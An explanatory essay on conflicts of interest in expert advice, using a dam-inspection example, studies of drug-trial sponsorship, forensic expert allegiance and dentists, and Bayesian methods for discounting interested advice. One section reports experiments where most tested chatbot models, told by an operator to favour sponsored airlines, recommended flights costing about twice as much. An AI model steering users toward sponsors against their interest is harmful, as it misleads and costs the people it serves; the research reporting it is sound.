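# Conflicts of interest in expert advice and the use of independent opinions

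## What a conflict of interest is and what relying on an expert involves

An expert has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from the decisions of people who rely on their judgement. For example, a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a conflict when advising a patient on whether to have one. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe cases with wider consequences. The accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom also sold those companies lucrative consulting, and the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the financial crisis worked for the firms whose bonds they were rating. Advice from an expert with a conflict may still be good, because the expert usually knows far more than the person asking, despite the financial interest.

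Suppose a town council owns an ageing dam. An engineer inspects it and tells the council it will fail within ten years unless the town replaces it. She owns shares in the firm that would rebuild it. Replacement is expensive, a failure would be far worse, and nobody on the council can check her calculations.

### Primary and secondary interests

Medicine still largely relies on a definition that Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, gave in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993) and reprinted in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2004). It starts from a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the integrity of research, which is set by the professional's duties. A secondary interest is something else the professional may want, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced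 by" the secondary one.

In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* requires only that the circumstances create a risk of undue influence. The new wording is better because "tends to be influenced" can suggest that influence has occurred, and a risk can exist even when nothing goes wrong.

For the dam, the primary interest is the town's interest in a sound judgement of whether the structure will hold. The secondary interest is the value of the engineer's shares. The shares give her a stake in the council's decision, which means she gains or loses something, in this case money, depending on what it decides. A stake alone does not make a conflict of interest. The adviser must also owe an impartial opinion, as the engineer does. A salesman from the construction firm has a stake too and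 might tell the council exactly what she told it, but nobody thinks he owes them an impartial opinion.

There is nothing wrong with owning shares, and Thompson and the Institute both treat most secondary interests as legitimate within limits. These interests include wanting promotion, recognition and the good of one's friends. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, which does not prove that money corrupts more than ambition does.

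The definition requires some agreement about which interest comes first. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, doubt that medicine has a ranking that holds in every context. A doctor who runs a clinical trial serves future patients as well as the current one, and any doctor who charges a fee has put some money ahead of a patient's interests. They also cite the philosopher Christopher Mayes's example of an Australian fertility company whose code of conduct makes the company and its shareholders its doctors' primary responsibility. Mayes argues that if doctors no longer know whom they serve first, the idea of a conflict of interest becomes hard to apply. The dam case avoids most of this trouble because the engineer knows the one thing the council wants from her.

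### What the term does not imply

The engineer may be scrupulous, and she may be right about the dam, but she still has a conflict of interest. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, argues that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anybody. The Institute calls a finding of conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". According to Wiersma and colleagues, lawyers already use the term this way and see no shame in it, while doctors tend to hear an accusation.

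Thompson gives three reasons not to rely on the common assurance from people with a conflict that money would never sway them: outsiders can seldom establish a motive, a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive, and people do not always know their own motives. Others with a conflict ask critics to judge the decision and ignore the finances, which is difficult because most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The council, for example, would have to wait ten years to test the engineer's forecast.

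Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. Undue influence becomes more likely as the stake grows relative to the person's income, as the tie gets longer and closer, and as the work leaves more to discretion. The engineer has far more discretion when she gives an overall opinion on how an old embankment will age than when she reads a gauge. A conflict is also more serious when many people bear the consequences and no independent colleague reviews the work. Even small stakes may matter, since the Institute cites research suggesting that minor gifts can influence decisions.

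Bias, dishonesty and incompetence are easy to confuse with a conflict of interest. Bias is an actual, systematic lean in someone's judgement or report. Owning the shares makes an engineer more likely to be biased but is not itself bias. An engineer who owns no shares may also be biased, perhaps because she once worked on a dam that burst. Dishonesty means saying what one does not believe. An incompetent engineer makes mistakes in both directions, condemning sound dams and passing dangerous ones.

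Differences of value are harder to separate out. Two engineers may agree on every measurement of a dam and still disagree about replacing it, because one thinks no town should live below a dam with even a one-in-fifty chance of failing. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, calls experts with strong values of this sort "interested experts". They need not have any money at stake.

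Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, object to counting commitments of that kind as conflicts of interest. They describe a 2005 case in which a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. He considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had given their careers to the research. On Bero and Grundy's account, a person can, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict of interest, as the engineer could by selling her shares, though she could not get rid of her training. A conflict of interest also pushes in a consistent direction, and its influence may spread well beyond one person, as a company's does when it sponsors a whole field.

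Wiersma and colleagues reply that status and reputation may motivate people at least as strongly as money. That may well be so, but it doesn't address the direction of the bias, which is the point the council can use. The shares favour "replace", whereas a desire for fame could favour either recommendation, since an engineer can make her name by condemning a dam or by saving one.

### How a stake distorts advice

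A stake can distort advice by three routes: lying, sincere but motivated judgement, and selection of what the adviser studies or reports.

When the council hears about the shares, it will probably first suspect the engineer of lying by calling the dam unsound when she believes it is sound. That lie would be risky for her, because another engineer can inspect the same dam.

She may equally well believe every word. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 volunteers into groups of four: the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. All of them read the same information. The agents advised their principals and then wrote a private valuation for the experimenters alone, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. They earned a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.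 The panel valued the company at $14 million, the sellers' agents at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million on average. When asked afterwards, agents admitted that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much.

The experimenters also varied how the agents earned their money, from a flat fee to a share in the principal's result, and found no significant effect on the private valuations. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias them. The experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, playing for a few dollars, so it cannot show that large sums have no effect. It does give a reason to worry about even an honest shareholder. *Conflict of Interest* (2004), published in *Social Justice Research*, offers one explanation, which is that self-interest works automatically and largely outside awareness, while professional duty takes deliberate thought,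 so people have trouble correcting for an influence they did not notice.

An expert can mislead without saying anything false by selecting which findings to report. Suppose the engineer drills twelve cores from the embankment, four show seepage, and her report describes only those four. Selection can also happen earlier, in the choice of what to examine. Bero and Grundy give the example of Coca-Cola, whose sponsorship of public health research steered work on obesity towards exercise and away from diet.

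Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a model to test how far selective evidence can mislead policy makers. They based it on the American tobacco industry, which promoted independent research that suited it and published the research it had funded only when the results were favourable. In the model, scientists compare a familiar option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Because chance strongly affects the results, some honest trials favour the worse option. A propagandist sends only those trials to policy makers, who also hear directly from some of the scientists and update their beliefs on everything they receive. Under many settings, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that misleading the public does not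 require outright fraud, which is riskier and often less effective.

The policy makers in that model do not allow for the propagandist's filtering of results, and they may count the same result twice when it reaches them by two paths. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a warier recipient, who cannot see how many further experiments the sender ran and may suspect that some results are missing. The council could at least ask how many cores the engineer drilled.

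These routes overlap. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes researchers with a financial interest who unintentionally skew their choice of data, and the engineer may likewise leave out eight dry cores because she sincerely thinks they are unrepresentative. The distinction still matters for what the council does next, because a threat of prosecution may deter a liar but does not prevent a sincere mistake. A colleague who rereads the engineer's report may catch bad reasoning about the four wet cores but will not learn about the eight dry cores she left out.

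### What an expert's word is worth

Anyone who knows very much normally relies on experts. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, opens by admitting that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypeople should evaluate what experts tell them and choose between experts who disagree.

The council knows that the engineer inspected the dam and said "replace", but it does not have the evidence she gathered. How strongly her advice suggests that the dam is unsafe depends on how often such an engineer says "replace" when the dam is unsafe and how often she says it when the dam is safe. "Unsafe" here means that the dam will fail within ten years unless the town replaces it.

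We first assume that the engineer has no stake, setting her shares aside. The council starts with a credence of 0.2 that the dam is unsafe, where a credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. The engineer says "replace" with probability 0.9 if the dam is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. Her report is therefore nine times as probable if the dam is unsafe as if it is safe, and this ratio, 0.9/0.1 = 9, is called the likelihood ratio of her report.

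Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, and it takes its simplest form in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The council's starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds back into a credence of 9/13, or about 0.69.

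The engineer is right nine times in ten, but when she condemns a dam like this one, the chance that it is unsafe is 69 per cent. Of 100 such dams, 20 are unsafe, and she condemns 18 of them. She also condemns 8 of the 80 safe dams by mistake. So 18 of the 26 dams she condemns are unsafe.

The council's final credence depends heavily on its starting credence. After the same report, a council that began at 0.5 would end at 0.9, and one that began at 0.01 would end at only about 0.08. If the engineer had said "leave it", the likelihood ratio would have been 1/9 and the credence would have dropped from 0.2 to about 0.03. An incompetent engineer, who says "replace" with probability 0.6 about unsafe dams and 0.4 about safe ones, has a ratio of 1.5, so her "replace" raises the council's credence only from 0.2 to 0.27. At a ratio of 1, the report doesn't change the council's credence.

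An adviser's stake mainly affects the 0.1, the probability that the council will hear "replace" about a safe dam. Lying, motivated judgement and selection all raise that probability, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Few councils could say precisely by how much, but they have to make some estimate because, as Loewenstein and colleagues point out, people who have no model of how a conflicted adviser behaves will not know what to do when told of a conflict and may ignore it.

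Knowing about both the report and the engineer's shareholding, the council has four choices. It can discount the report, giving it less weight because of who wrote it. It can defer, adopting the engineer's judgement in place of its own, because even a biased expert may see more than a council that has never inspected a dam. It can ask someone else, though a second engineer who owns the same shares or works from the same four cores may add very little. Or it can wait for more measurements, though the dam will continue to age in the meantime.

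## How far a financial stake moves expert judgement

To decide how much to discount the engineer's report, the council needs to know roughly how much a financial stake usually shifts an expert's judgement. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine and the courts, where researchers can find or set up cases in which many experts answer the same question but different parties pay them.

### Who pays for medical research

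Companies that make drugs and medical devices fund much of the research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) examines whether the results of that research differ from those of studies with other funding. It is a review of 75 papers that compared the two, written for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

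Industry-funded studies were more likely than independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27. A risk ratio is the rate in one group divided by the rate in another, so if 50 in every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 industry-funded ones would. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reviewers could not calculate a combined figure for how large the benefits looked, because the papers that measured this were too different.

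The gap was a little wider, at 1.34, for overall conclusions, though Lundh and colleagues rate that evidence as weaker. Conclusions also agreed with a study's own results less often when industry had paid for the study. Only six papers looked at this, but the finding suggests that some of the slant enters when researchers write up their results. For harms, four papers gave an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether industry funding made a difference.

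Checking how each study was done may not reveal the problem. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-funded and other studies in how researchers randomised the patients, whether anyone could foresee the next patient's treatment, how many patients dropped out, or whether the report omitted outcomes. Industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

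There may be an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, and a firm will prefer to test the drugs it expects to succeed, so its studies would look better even without any bias. A firm may also test its drug against a weak competitor, which slants the choice of comparison more than the findings. A comparison across many different products cannot separate these possibilities from bias. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but the figure of 1.27 shows only that the two are associated.

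### The same drugs under different sponsors

To avoid this problem, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors but were funded by different companies, universities or governments.

Her opening example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993. Over the next decade and a half, Wyeth funded trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three that had other funding. All seventeen trials were randomised and double-blind and compared the same two drugs, so Effexor's merits cannot explain why the results varied with the funding.

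Because three trials are very few, Oostrom assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and made the same kind of comparison wherever the sponsorship varied. Her figures for paroxetine, another antidepressant, illustrate the method. They give the share of patients who responded to treatment, which usually means that their depression score fell by at least half.

| Trials of paroxetine against a placebo | Responded on paroxetine | Responded on placebo | Paroxetine's lead |
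|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Manufacturer not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Patients given the placebo also did better in the manufacturer's trials, so comparing 47 with 25 directly would exaggerate the effect of sponsorship. Subtracting the placebo result removes whatever helped both groups, and paroxetine's lead over the placebo was still 14 points larger when its manufacturer was involved. Oostrom found a difference in the same direction for four of the five drugs she could compare with a placebo this way, and for 27 of 37 combinations of active drugs.

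Across all the trials, a drug did better by 0.17 standard deviations when its maker was a sponsor. A standard deviation measures how widely results spread, and using it allowed Oostrom to combine trials with different rating scales. On average, drugs beat the placebo, or the weakest drug in the trial, by 0.35 standard deviations. The sponsorship effect was about half as large as that average lead, so when Oostrom writes that sponsored drugs look 49 per cent more effective, she is referring to the size of the lead and not to the number of patients who recover.

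Oostrom also found that firms fund more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, so the innocent explanation is partly true. These choices inflate the raw association between funding and results, but they cannot explain a difference in results between trials of the same drugs.

Sponsorship was not random, so the trials might still differ in other ways. For instance, sponsored trials tended to be about four years earlier, and a drug's first results may be unusually good by luck. The estimate fell to about 0.14 when Oostrom allowed for how long a drug had been on the market, and to 0.10 when she gave large trials more weight. For antipsychotics alone, where she had fewer trials, she could not rule out an effect of zero.

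The effect was 83 per cent of the average lead when she compared companies only with other companies, and 39 per cent when she compared them with universities and governments. This makes sense if money is responsible, because two rival manufacturers want opposite results from the same comparison, while a university usually has no reason to prefer either drug.

An effect of this size could change decisions. Oostrom estimates that if the drugs in her sample had looked 0.17 standard deviations worse, American regulators would have approved 70 per cent of them instead of 77 per cent. The calculation is rough and assumes that regulators responded to the trial results and made no allowance for who had paid for the trials.

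### The trials that nobody published

A sponsor can improve its results by designing trials to suit its drug or by publishing only the trials that went well.

Oostrom describes a dispute over trial design. In 1996 a review without industry funding found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective against major depression. A critic objected that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to help such people.

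She found no general pattern of this sort in her own data. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs used similar doses, lasted about as long and enrolled similarly ill patients. The trials may have differed in ways she could not observe, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

Selective publication seems to matter much more. Suppose a company runs four trials of a drug that is really 2 points better than its rival. By chance, the drug's lead comes out at −3, 0, 4 and 7 points. If the company publishes only the two best trials, readers see an average lead of 5.5 points, although every published number is correct.

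Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, so she could check which kinds of result tended not to be published. A better result made publication clearly more likely when the drug's manufacturer was involved, but made little difference otherwise.

How much of the gap this explains depends on how many other trials are missing. Adding the 77 trials back reduces the sponsorship effect by about 20 per cent, but many more are probably missing. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials in a public register for 2006 to 2010 and had results for only 23 per cent of them, which suggests that researchers ran roughly four trials for every one whose results she could see. If each of the 77 stands for four similar trials, the effect shrinks by about half. If researchers ran four trials for every one in her whole sample, and the missing ones resembled the 77, it shrinks by about 90 per cent.

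Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect. That is plausible, though the 90 per cent figure depends on guesses about unpublished trials, and she reports large margins of error. Publication bias would also help to explain the puzzle in the Cochrane review, because the standard checks grade trials one at a time and reviewers cannot grade those that were never published.

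Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Registration makes it easier to notice when a trial goes unpublished. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the requirement to about 0.07 afterwards. Among registered trials it was close to zero, although these made up only 12 per cent of her sample.

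Registration may not explain all of the improvement, because attitudes to openness were changing at the same time and a 2007 American law required many trials to report their results. Many researchers still do not report them. But the council could use the same idea by asking its next engineer to state in advance how many cores she will drill and where.

### Experts who believed they worked for one side

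Companies usually decide which trials to publish, so the drug studies do not show whether an individual expert who has all the evidence will interpret it differently because of who is paying.

Some American states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if they seem too dangerous to release, and each side in the case may hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess the risk. Palo Alto University's guidance for forensic psychologists describes an early study of real cases in which opposing experts scored the same offenders on a standard psychopathy checklist. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the differences consistently favoured the side that had hired the expert.

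This pattern could arise because lawyers hire experts who already lean their way, or because experts start to lean toward the side that hires them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that only a true experiment can separate these explanations.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) used an elaborate deception to test whether experts favour the side that hires them, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment instruments if they would return for paid work a few weeks later. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training and 108 came back to score case files at $100 each. A lawyer met them for about fifteen minutes and claimed to represent either the prosecution or the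 defence, depending on which group they had been randomly assigned to. Everyone scored the same offenders from old files, and only four of the 108 guessed that the lawyer's case was invented.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence, with differences of up to d = 0.85. The statistic d is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so it measures the effect of taking a side relative to the ordinary disagreement among experts on the same side. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if taking a side had no effect.

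On the psychopathy checklist, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of these pairs, whereas ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. A six-point gap can matter because a score of 30 or more is usually considered dangerous.

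The experts were assigned to sides at random, so the lawyers' choice of experts cannot explain the result. This is stronger evidence of causation than anything in the drug studies, but it is less clear that money was the cause. Both sides paid the same fee whatever the scores, so an expert could profit from a high or low score only indirectly, perhaps by pleasing a client who might offer more work. Feeling part of a team may have been enough, as it seems to have been for the flat-fee agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment on the sale of a company. An engineer whose shares rise when the council follows her advice has a more direct incentive, and the effect on her could be larger or smaller.

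The experiment also had no neutral group, so the gap between the two sides' scores could mean that the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both.

The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which is simpler than the psychopathy checklist. This fits the idea that a conflict of interest matters more when the work leaves more to the expert's discretion. The quality of the evidence may matter too. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study of experts who evaluated police interviews with child victims. The researchers found that taking a side affected how the experts handled evidence in some circumstances but not others. Contrary to the summary's title, they suggest that the effect is more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed.

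Murrie and Boccaccini report that, in follow-up surveys, experts knew allegiance was a problem in general but often failed to see their own vulnerability to it. Those in the public sector thought private practitioners were most at risk, and older experts blamed younger ones.

### Dentists and an unnecessary filling

A dentist who recommends a filling usually earns money by doing it, so dentists are closer to the engineer's position than advisers paid a flat fee are. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one test patient to 180 dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. A credence good, such as a filling or a new dam, is one whose buyer may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it.

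The patient had a small patch of decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Four dentists who advised the researchers examined him independently, and all agreed that under Swiss guidelines he needed no filling. He took the same X-ray to appointments with 180 dentists, and 50 of them (28 per cent) recommended at least one filling.

Those fifty dentists disagreed widely about treatment. They each proposed between one and six fillings, in at least 13 different teeth overall, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, according to a 2017 draft by Gottschalk and colleagues.

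The 28 per cent figure is a false-alarm rate, like the engineer's 0.1 chance of condemning a safe dam. It does not show how much of the error is due to money, because the researchers did not vary what the dentists stood to gain. They also acknowledge that some dentists may have misread the X-ray, although the researchers' advisers thought the case left little room for error.

Some details suggest a financial motive. Dentists who recommended a filling could offer an appointment after about six working days on average, compared with nearly ten for the others, as one would expect if dentists with too few patients look harder for work. Practice owners, who keep the profits, were about 16 percentage points more likely than employees to recommend a filling, but this difference was only marginally significant. Dentists may also have short waiting lists because they are less competent and patients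 avoid them.

The patient's clothes also mattered. On ordinary visits, dentists recommended fillings 38 per cent of the time when he dressed cheaply and 20 per cent of the time when he wore an expensive suit. Misread X-rays alone would not explain this gap, and neither would a simple desire for money, since a richer patient might seem easier to overcharge. The gap disappeared when he said he had also sent his X-ray to an online advice service.

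Gottschalk and colleagues describe an experiment in Chinese hospitals that did vary the financial stake. Lu (2014) sent doctors insured and uninsured patients, some of whom indicated that they would buy their drugs at the hospital. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for the insured patients, but only when they would receive a kickback on the drugs. This is more direct evidence that payment changes advice, although here it did so only when the patient was insured.

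### Chatbots with sponsors

Companies have begun to sell advertising in their AI chatbots, which gives them a financial stake in what the chatbots recommend. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, published in April, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions suggested favouring certain airlines, and each model had to recommend either a flight from one of those airlines or a similar flight at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In May, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten open models and two of the OpenAI models from the first study. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent on the open models and from 53 per cent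 to zero on the OpenAI ones. The table may have contributed little, because a request for the cheapest acceptable flight, with no discussion of sponsorship, cut the rates to 2.4 and 6.5 per cent. Both experiments measured how readily models follow an operator's hint, which is different from an adviser's temptation to earn money. Models released since then may behave differently.

### From the average to one adviser

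These figures are averages and may not apply to the one engineer the council is dealing with. Not every forensic expert showed biased scoring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Of the 180 Swiss dentists, 130 recommended no filling, although a filling would have earned them money.

Very different groups of experts can produce the same average. A gap of three points on the psychopathy checklist could mean that taking a side shifts every expert's score by three points, or that it shifts the scores of a third of the experts by nine points and the rest not at all. If every expert is slightly biased, it makes sense to discount all their opinions slightly. If a few are heavily biased, the same discount is too large for most experts and much too small for the others.

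A single expert's score does not show whether the side that hired them influenced it, because someone who gives an offender a high score for the prosecution might have given the same score for the defence. Likewise, the council cannot know what the engineer would have said about this dam if she had owned no shares.

The averages still give the council good reason to expect an engineer with shares in the construction firm to lean somewhat towards "replace", even if it knows nothing else about her. The size of that lean is much less certain, because these studies dealt with drugs, offenders, teeth and flights. The council would learn more about her from a record of her earlier inspections, including some in which she had nothing to gain, than from any of these averages.

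## How much weight interested advice keeps

If an engineer with no stake says "replace", the council's credence that the dam is unsafe rises from 0.2 to 0.69. That figure is too high for the council's engineer because she owns shares that may sway her, and the council has only a rough idea of how much. It can still guess and work out what follows. Suppose there is a probability of 0.5 that she would say "replace" whatever this dam's condition, and that otherwise she reports as she would without the shares.

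The calculation is the same whether the adviser would be lying or would believe her own biased judgement, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' study did.

The council can now hear "replace" either because of the shares or because of an honest inspection:

- If the dam is unsafe, the probability of "replace" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.
- If the dam is safe, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

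The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 0.95/0.55, or 1.73, so the council's credence rises only from 0.20 to 0.30. Of 100 such dams, the engineer condemns 19 of the 20 unsafe ones and 44 of the 80 safe ones, so only 19 of the 63 dams she condemns are unsafe.

Other guesses about the bias give these results:

| Probability that she says "replace" regardless | Likelihood ratio of "replace" | Council's credence afterwards |
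|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The ratio falls fastest when the chance of bias is low. A one-in-ten chance nearly halves the ratio, because it nearly doubles the rate of false alarms, from 0.10 to 0.19. Greater skill does little to help. If the probability that the engineer says "replace" regardless is *b*, the ratio can never exceed 1/*b*, since the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least *b*. When *b* is 0.5, even an engineer who never made an honest mistake would have a ratio of only 2, and her "replace" would raise the council's credence to 0.33.

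### Why the credence does not fall below its starting point

The credence in the table never drops below 0.2, however strong the bias. As long as the engineer has some chance of reporting honestly, she is at least slightly more likely to report "replace" if the dam is unsafe than if it is safe. A council that learned of the shares only after reading her report should lower its credence from 0.69 to 0.30. This decrease only removes support that the report had seemed to give, and is not evidence that the dam is sound.

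The engineer's advice to replace a dam would be evidence that the dam is safe only if she gave that advice more often about safe dams than about unsafe ones. Her shares give her no reason to do that, because she profits just as much from replacing an unsafe dam.

Formal models of testimony differ on whether an unreliable source can ever lower belief in what it asserts. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) compares two of them. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source's report is no better than a coin flip, so it carries no information. A model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allows for sources who tend to say the opposite of the truth, so a report from such a source can lower belief in what it asserts.

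Collins and colleagues then tested how people respond in practice by asking 91 volunteers to rate how convincing some claims were, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. Ratings rose by 1.9 points on average when the source was reliable and fell by 0.7 when it was not. The unreliable sources included a salesperson on commission who praised an oven, but also a five-year-old with a toy weather station, so the drop is not specifically a reaction to financial interests. The drop may also be partly reasonable, because people who read a claim with no source may assume that an ordinary, competent person made it, and they should lower their rating when they learn otherwise. But a council would be wrong to take a shareholder's "replace" as a sign that the dam was sound.

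### Advice against interest

Suppose the engineer tells the council to leave the dam alone. This is advice against interest, since she loses money if the council follows it. In the model she gives it only when she is reporting honestly, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the dam is unsafe and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it is safe. Both figures are half what they would be if she held no shares, so the ratio between them is still 1 to 9. The council's credence that the dam is unsafe therefore falls from 0.2 to about 0.03, the same as if she had no stake.

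Advice against interest may even be stronger than the same advice from an independent engineer. This happens if the shares affect only the doubtful cases. Suppose that dams look clean, doubtful or bad on inspection, with these probabilities:

| | Looks clean | Looks doubtful | Looks bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dam | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe dam | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

An engineer with no stake passes both the clean and the doubtful dams, so her "leave it" has a ratio of 1 to 9. If a shareholder condemns the doubtful dams and passes only the clean ones, her "leave it" has a ratio of 0.02 to 0.70, or 1 to 35, and lowers the council's credence to below 0.01. Her "replace" has a ratio of 3.3 to 1 and raises that credence to 0.45.

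American courts rely on similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made out of court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so contrary to their financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court observed that even people "who are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

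The court read the exception narrowly, so it covers only the self-incriminating parts of a confession. The council should divide the engineer's advice in the same way. If she says the dam will hold provided the town buys a monitoring system from her firm, only the claim that the dam will hold goes against her interest.

The rule gives a reason to think a speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. If an engineer who is right only 60 per cent of the time said "leave it", the council's credence would fall only from 0.2 to 0.14. The advice must also be against her interest overall, which it might not be if she owns a larger holding in a company that repairs old dams, or is giving up one contract to win the council's trust before a bigger one.

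### Correcting a number

Advisers often give a figure instead of a verdict. Suppose the council wants to know how many litres of water seep through the dam each minute. Based on similar dams, it expects about 100, with a standard deviation of 10 and so a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 100. The engineer reports 130, and her measurements have an error variance of 25. Because a high figure favours replacement, the council expects her to exaggerate by 10.

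If the council is certain that the exaggeration is exactly 10, it can subtract it and treat her report as 120. It then combines 120 with its own estimate of 100, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the weight on her corrected report is:

council's variance / (council's variance + engineer's error variance) = 100/125 = 0.8

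The new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116. An unbiased engineer who reported 120 would have left the council with the same estimate and the same remaining variance, 20. The council therefore loses no information when it knows the size of the exaggeration, just as someone who knows that a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy can still use it to find their weight.

Now suppose that the exaggeration averages 10 but has a variance of 100, so that it could easily be zero or 20. The council still subtracts 10, but it must add the new variance to that of the engineer's measurement error, for a total of 125. The weight on her report falls to 100/225, or 0.44, and the estimate falls to about 109. The remaining variance is 56 instead of 20.

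Medical statisticians handle flawed studies in much the same way. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues reanalysed eight studies, only one of them a randomised trial, of a treatment that protects the later babies of women with Rhesus-negative blood. For each study, assessors filled in a checklist of possible biases and marked a range for the size of each. Correcting for these biases made the treatment look better, moving the combined result about 10 per cent further from "no effect", but also nearly tripled the result's variance.

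Giving a report less weight is no substitute for subtracting its bias. If the council gave the engineer's uncorrected 130 a weight of 0.44, it would arrive at 113 instead of 109. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, patient registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. These weights assume that the average bias is zero or that the researchers have already corrected for it. An engineer with shares in the construction firm probably has an average bias well above zero.

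Studies of past research can provide an estimate of the average bias to subtract. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* cites a study of 228 meta-analyses, which combine the results of similar trials. In that study, problems with randomisation and a lack of blinding were associated with an exaggeration of about 10 per cent on average. But the weight a result should keep depends on how much the bias varies between studies, and Turner and colleagues found that published work on bias usually did not report this variation. Oostrom's sponsorship effect of 0.17 standard deviations is also only an average.

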